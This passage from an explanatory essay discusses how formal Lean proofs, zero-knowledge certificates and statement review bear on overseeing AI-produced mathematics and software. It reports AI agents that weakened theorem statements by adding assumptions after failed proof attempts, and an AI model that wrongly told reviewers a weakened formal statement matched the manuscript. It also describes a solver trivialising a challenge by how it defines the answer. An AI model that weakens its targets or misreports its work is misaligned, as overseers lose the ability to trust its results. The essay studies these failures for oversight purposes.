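Kim also surveys machine-checked work on systems related to GKR. The work on GordieHowe addresses missing constraints directly by having Lean's kernel check evidence that each compiled circuit enforces the rules it should. Another project, Longfellow, covers a model of a non-interactive verifier but assumes the circuit is correct. A complete guarantee would need both kinds of result for the same system.

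Ix's certified checker addresses kernel bugs. A theorem shows that every set of declarations it accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out soundness bugs like last summer's. The checker derives from con-leche, which accepts none of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, although it returns no verdict on three of them. But Ix's certificates don't yet benefit from the theorem, because they are for runs of IxVM, which the theorem doesn't cover.

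The tools that people use to verify zero-knowledge programs can also have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in one of these tools, the solver cvc5, that could have led users to approve an incorrect set of constraints. A solver that produced a proof for a small kernel to check would reduce this risk.

### Asking for two certificates

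A verifier could also demand certificates from two unrelated zkVMs. To pass off 42 as a prime, a forger would then have to find a flaw in both. This protects well against missing constraints but much less well against bugs in the guest program. In the Google case, the exploit that hid the Toffoli gates depended on details of the compiled code, so a different zkVM might have stopped it. But the failure to check for repeated qubits was in the source code, and any zkVM would have reproduced it.

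The two certificates should therefore come from different kernels as well as different zkVMs. Even then, both zkVMs might depend on the same hash function or the same conjecture about Reed–Solomon codes.

Asking for two certificates roughly doubles the computation needed for proving, so it also roughly doubles the number of verifiers needed to break even. A verifier who has the proof file for Lean's core library can instead run nano-lean as a second check in about four seconds.

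## Does cheaper checking help people oversee what an AI has proved?

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, had AI agents turn 20 research papers on mathematical optimization into Lean projects. Every project compiled without a `sorry`, so Lean's kernel had accepted every proof. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers and found that 21 of the 494 items differed in meaning. Faster checking would not have exposed any of the 21, because all the proofs were valid.

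### How often is the formal statement wrong?

Thirteen of the 20 papers had no such errors, but in the worst, a quarter of the items were wrong. The system already included an agent that compared each statement with the paper and another that repaired mismatches. Some errors probably entered later, while the agents were looking for proofs. After repeated failures, the agents could add an assumption to a statement, and in one case they assumed key facts they should have proved. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted economics library, reports the same kind of mistake.

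Experts make these errors too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed each statement, and several AI audits then found mistakes in 11 statements. In seven other papers, the audits showed that the main theorem was false as printed, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption. The team fixed all of these before release.

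In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined a benchmark of 488 competition problems that researchers had used for years and found that more than half of the formal statements didn't match the problems in English. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's library of the same name, which collects formal statements of research problems and has also needed many corrections.

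| Statements | Written by | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 494 items from optimization papers (Bai and colleagues) | AI agents | 21 (4%) |
| 50 theorems from the *Annals* (Browning and colleagues) | Experts, with a review | 11 (22%) |
| 488 competition problems (Ospanov and colleagues) | People | More than half |
| 3,604 statements in Formal Conjectures, as of October 2026 (Browning and colleagues) | People, later with AI help | 511 corrections |

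These figures show that wrong statements are a far more common problem than kernel bugs. They don't show that AI agents are more careful than experts, because the *Annals* theorems are harder to state than most items in the optimization papers, and many of the competition problems had only been simplified.

Most of the errors come from translation. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 corrected cases, and in at least 83% of them the English statement was accurate and clear. Lean's conventions cause some of these errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, and that 2/0 also equals 0. It also describes a problem about the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but it included 0, which is trivially a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore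 contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them.

AI reviewers help, but they miss a lot. An automated judge approved about 97% of one translation model's output on the competition problems, while people accepted only 66%. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 197 cases from real Lean projects. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of them correctly. Its scores imply that it missed about 18 of the 110 bad statements and rejected about 16 of the 87 good ones. These cases may be harder than usual because the researchers looked for ones with suspected errors. Another AI model proposed the reference answers, and a person decided the uncertain ones. An AI review is worth running, since the *Annals* audits found errors that experts had missed, but it's too unreliable to be the only review.

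### A valid proof of a weaker theorem

One of the clearest examples comes from 173 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released with Lean proofs. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined one called HyperbolicObstruction. The manuscript is about simplicial complexes, which are shapes built by gluing together points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Its main theorem is that there is a two-dimensional complex with certain unusual properties.

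In Lean, the theorem reads

```
theorem main : MainStatement
```

which says nothing until the reader opens the definition of `MainStatement`. That definition begins with "there is a finite complex K" and goes on to list conditions on K. None of them requires K to be two-dimensional. The requirement could still be part of what "finite complex" means, so the reader has to open that definition too. It records the vertices and says which sets of vertices form a face, but it sets no limit on the size of a face. One of the other conditions mentions triangles, but it only restricts how one may deform a loop within the complex.

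The formal theorem is therefore weaker than the one in the manuscript. If someone proved it with a five-dimensional complex, the kernel would accept the proof, but the manuscript's claim would remain open. OpenAI discloses the omission in its notes on the project, but when Shen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the whole project, it reported that the formal statement matched the manuscript's.

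They also built a tool, LeanTrace, that starts from the theorem and collects only the definitions that affect its meaning, ignoring all proofs. For this theorem it kept 24 of 4,550 declarations, which reduces what a reviewer has to read by a factor of about 190 without any sampling. This helps someone trying to oversee an AI's mathematics much more than a faster check of the proof would.

### Fixing the statement before the proof arrives

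Comparator accepts only a proof of the statement in the user's challenge file, so a prover can't change the meaning of that statement unnoticed. It would reject a solution that redefined `+` as multiplication, as in Rute's example.

A Lean file can run any program while it compiles, so a malicious solution could alter the challenge file. *Comparator*, the documentation from Lean's developers at the Lean FRO, therefore assumes that the user hasn't compiled the solution before checking it.

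Comparator takes the challenge itself on trust. Its documentation gives an example of a bad one, in which the author wants a solver to decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. With a shorter name for the answer, it is

```
def Answer : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer := sorry
```

The author expects the solver to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`. A solver can instead define `Answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem then becomes the claim that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds, which takes one step to prove. Comparator accepts this, and the documentation warns that somebody must inspect any definition that a solver fills in.

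Suppose that the solver runs the kernel in a zkVM and sends a succinct argument instead of the proof. The hash of the kernel is right, the hash of the statement matches, and the soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Everything the certificate establishes is true, but the theorem is still empty, because the certificate does not correct mistakes in the statement. A certificate for HyperbolicObstruction would likewise show that the kernel had accepted `MainStatement` with the dimension still missing.

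Having the statement reviewed in advance helps. The Formal Conjectures library already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem when people announced solutions to them in 2026, and formal proofs using those statements confirmed both results. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses the library's statement, changing only details such as names and notation. Nobody could have adjusted these statements to suit the proofs. The Navier–Stokes theorem covers two of the four versions in the official prize problem, those in which an outside force drives the fluid. In September, Gusev and Bernal Neira still listed comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim as part of an unfinished review.

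An old, public statement can also be wrong. In November 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved the library's version of Erdős problem 124. In a discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. The formal version did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The larger problem was in the original text, so even a perfect translation would have reproduced it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis when he posed the question, and that without it the answer follows from a known result.

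Epoch AI, a research group, combines these precautions in a benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures. It took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures, had a mathematician review the ones that AI formalized, and accepts only proofs that pass Comparator. Epoch AI still warns in its announcement that the new statements may contain errors.

### Twelve statements instead of 249 pages

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to, or major advances on, ten long-standing problems, including the construction of a "non-sofic" group, which group theorists had sought for years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the model to write them up, and the model then formalized each one in Lean.

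The manuscript has 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post by a small software company, points out that a reader who trusts the kernel can start from a much shorter list. One file in the release lists twelve main results, with the Lean declaration and axioms for each. The main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`. Quartz (2026) took the absence of `sorry` to mean that every step was fully verified, which is fair for the proofs but doesn't cover the twelve statements. The file gave the statements' review status as "agent-reviewed", so the release recorded no human review of their translation into Lean.

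A reviewer would have to read more than the twelve statements, because each depends on definitions. If each needed 24 declarations, as HyperbolicObstruction does, the reviewer would have about 290 to read, which would take an expert 48 hours at ten minutes each. The official kernel took 11 minutes to check the Navier–Stokes proof. If it takes about as long to check these ten in total, a certificate that reduced checking time to zero would shorten the whole review by less than half a percent.

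Mathematicians also want more than correctness. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Henry Yuen, whose earlier work Astra extended in its result on quantum games. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean formalization, but said he didn't yet understand why anyone would have tried this approach. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, nine mathematicians wrote a 19-page companion paper. A short certificate would give people like Yuen less to study than the proof does.

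### Proofs about software and AI behaviour

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that people can control very powerful AI only by building it to provably meet requirements they have set. AI could do the hard work of finding the proofs. People would rely on a simple checker, so they would not have to trust the AI that found the proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, and an auditor can check the proof.

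A train controller illustrates how the world model, specification and proof fit together. Suppose that in the world model the brakes slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, and the specification requires the train to stop before a red signal. A train moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 450 metres at 30 metres per second. At that speed, a controller that always starts braking at least 450 metres before the signal meets the specification, and a kernel can check a proof of this.

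On wet rails the deceleration may be only 0.6 m/s², in which case the train would need 750 metres to stop and would pass the signal by 300 metres. The proof would still be valid, but it applies only to a train that slows down faster.

Critics of the programme focus on this gap. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach, because a proof can cover only a rough model of that world. Ordinary software can also be hard to specify correctly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose engineers had to revise the specification many times to make it describe what they intended.

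Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include its own uncertainty, so that the proof can bound the risk. For the train, the model could allow any deceleration from 0.5 upwards, and the controller would then brake 900 metres before the signal. This is a good answer where engineers can measure the range. It's much less convincing for an AI that gives advice or writes software, because nobody knows which numbers would correspond to the deceleration or how to write "harm" as a formula.

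Neither side's argument depends on succinct checking. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument requires checking a proof to be far easier than finding one, which is already true with an ordinary kernel. The critics' objection would be just as strong if checking took no computation. Succinct arguments might matter for one part of the proposal, in which chips run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, although a signature from the manufacturer would often be enough.

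A proof about a program also has to cover the program that runs. In Rute's discussion of Lean checkers, Niels Voss says that verifying the behaviour of compiled Lean code is far harder than verifying Lean proofs. Lean replaces many functions with faster versions that nobody has proved equivalent, and it doesn't track which of these a program uses, as it does with axioms. Voss also describes a homework problem that asks for a program that takes a number and returns a larger prime. A student could prove separately that such a function exists and submit a program that runs forever. Lean would accept it as having the required type, because the specification doesn't require the program to finish.

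### Proving a property of secret code

A developer may want to convince a regulator that a program is safe without showing the program to anyone. A kernel alone isn't enough here, because the regulator has no file to run it on. Laufer and colleagues designed zkPi with this situation in mind.

The public statement has to refer to the program without revealing it. The developer can do this with the kind of commitment that µLean uses for proofs, a hash h of the program C combined with a random secret r. Let S be the safety property and π the formal proof. The arrangement is then

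```
public:   S, h, the kernel's hash, the permitted axioms
secret:   C, r, π
claim:    hash(C, r) = h, and the kernel accepts π as a proof of S(C)
```

The steps are:

1. The regulator reads S and all its definitions, including the ones that say what it means to run a program, and approves them.
2. The developer publishes h, which commits it to that program.
3. The developer runs the kernel in a zkVM on the secret inputs. The guest program also recomputes the hash, so that the program in the theorem and the program in the commitment are the same.
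4. The regulator verifies the zero-knowledge certificate against S, h and the kernel's hash.

The certificate has to show that the developer knows such a program, not just that one exists. This is because some harmless program almost certainly has the same hash as a dangerous one, although nobody could find it. SNARKs provide the stronger guarantee, which is why "argument of knowledge" is part of the name.

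A weak S is dangerous because the regulator sees nothing else. Suppose S requires that a user has approved every payment in the program's log. A program could satisfy this and still make unapproved payments, as long as it didn't log them. An inspector with the source code might notice, but someone who had only a certificate could not. S should instead cover every payment the program sends, so it must define what counts as sending a payment in terms of the program's instructions.

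The certificate also says nothing about which program is in use. To connect h with the deployed program, the regulator needs something more:

- The machine's start-up code can hash the program with r and refuse to run it if the result isn't h. A chip can then sign a report of the hash. The regulator has to trust the chip and the start-up code.
- The developer can attach a certificate to each output, showing that the program behind h produced it. This avoids trusting the hardware but requires a slow proving step every time.
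- An inspector can visit and compare the hashes, which only covers the machines that the inspector sees.

If C is source code, the developer also has to show that the deployed binary was compiled from it, for example by running the compiler in a zkVM. Every update needs a new proof and a new commitment. And no certificate can show that the developer isn't running a different program somewhere else.

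Google's certificate for its secret quantum circuits is the best-known use of a similar method. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls it the first use of zero knowledge to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly. Google's task was easier than a software developer's would be, because Google only had to show that the circuits existed, not that any machine was running them. Trail of Bits still forged a better result. This is a serious warning for regulators, who couldn't examine the secret object either.

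It is simpler for a regulator with legal powers to read the code under a duty of confidentiality, run several kernels on the proof and keep a copy in case a kernel turns out to have a bug. Secret proofs are most useful where nobody will grant such access, as between rival companies or between governments that don't trust each other. The published tests of zkPi used theorems from Lean's libraries, so they don't show how well the method would work on a large program.

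### Agents that sell proofs to each other

Secrecy can also matter when AI agents trade results. A buyer wants to know that a proof is valid before paying for it, but the seller doesn't want to show it before being paid, because a buyer who has seen the proof no longer needs to buy it.

A zero-knowledge certificate can solve this. The seller encrypts the proof with a key, sends the encrypted file, and publishes a hash of the key. The certificate shows that a key with this hash decrypts the file into a proof that the kernel accepts. The buyer then puts the payment into a blockchain contract that releases the money to whoever reveals the key. If the seller doesn't reveal the key by a deadline, the buyer gets a refund.

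The arrangement protects the two agents from each other but does little for the people responsible for them. If the lemma's definitions differ from the ones the buyer intended, the buyer has paid for a valid proof of the wrong statement. People who want to inspect the work later also need the decrypted file, so they should require their agents to keep it.

The statement being proved matters just as much when the buyer is a blockchain contract that can't run a kernel. If a contract offered a prize for the `Answer` challenge above, it would pay the first person to submit the one-step proof.

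### Which model produced the output?

A proof kernel can't check some important claims about AI-written mathematics. According to noze, the files accompanying OpenAI's ten results name Astra as the model and give a running time of one week. Shortly afterwards, Levent Alpöge said that Claude Fable had solved five of the same problems in a day without internet access. Lean can confirm the theorems but neither of these accounts, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

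Checking a proof of a theorem takes much less work than finding one, but there is no similarly easy way to check a claim that a certain model gave a certain answer. The obvious way is to run the model again on the same input, which takes as much computation as the original run. The checker also needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, which companies usually keep secret. Even an honest rerun can give a different answer, because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order.

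A succinct argument can replace the repeat run. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and then certifies that those weights produced the output from a given input. Most of the computation consists of multiplying large matrices, for which there is a simple spot-check. To test whether AB = C, choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For example, take

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed C = | 19  22 |    r = | 1 |
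    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                | 43  51 |        | 3 |
```

Here Br is (23, 31), so A(Br) is (85, 193). But Cr is (85, 196), so the claimed product is wrong. Its last entry should be 50. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the test takes 75 million multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes 125 billion. Over a finite field, a wrong product passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. In this version, the verifier has to read the matrices. A succinct argument uses related polynomial tests so that the weights can stay secret.

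In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported certifying a full run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a certificate smaller than 200 KB. Such a run normally takes about a second or less on a data-centre GPU, so certifying it probably took around a thousand times as long, or more. That is reasonable for a single important answer, but the Navier–Stokes run produced about 130 billion tokens (the units in which a model writes), according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. If each 15-minute certificate covered 2,000 tokens, one machine would take about 1,900 years to certify the whole run, and OpenAI's model is presumably much larger than the one in *zkLLM*. Newer provers may be faster, but certifying a whole research project would still require an enormous speed-up.

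Such a certificate would also omit much about how the result was produced. The developer could run the model a thousand times and publish only the best answer. The input could contain a person's key idea. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a closely related problem, says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of his progress. OpenAI says that it ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent. A certificate could show the exact text the model received, but it could not show what the people who wrote it had heard from others.

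An auditor who may use the model's weights can check its answers with less computation by repeating a random sample of runs, allowing for small rounding differences. If a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 100 random checks have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one substitution. But if only one answer in a million is false, 100 checks will find a false answer in only about one audit in 10,000, so an important answer needs its own repeat run or its own certificate.
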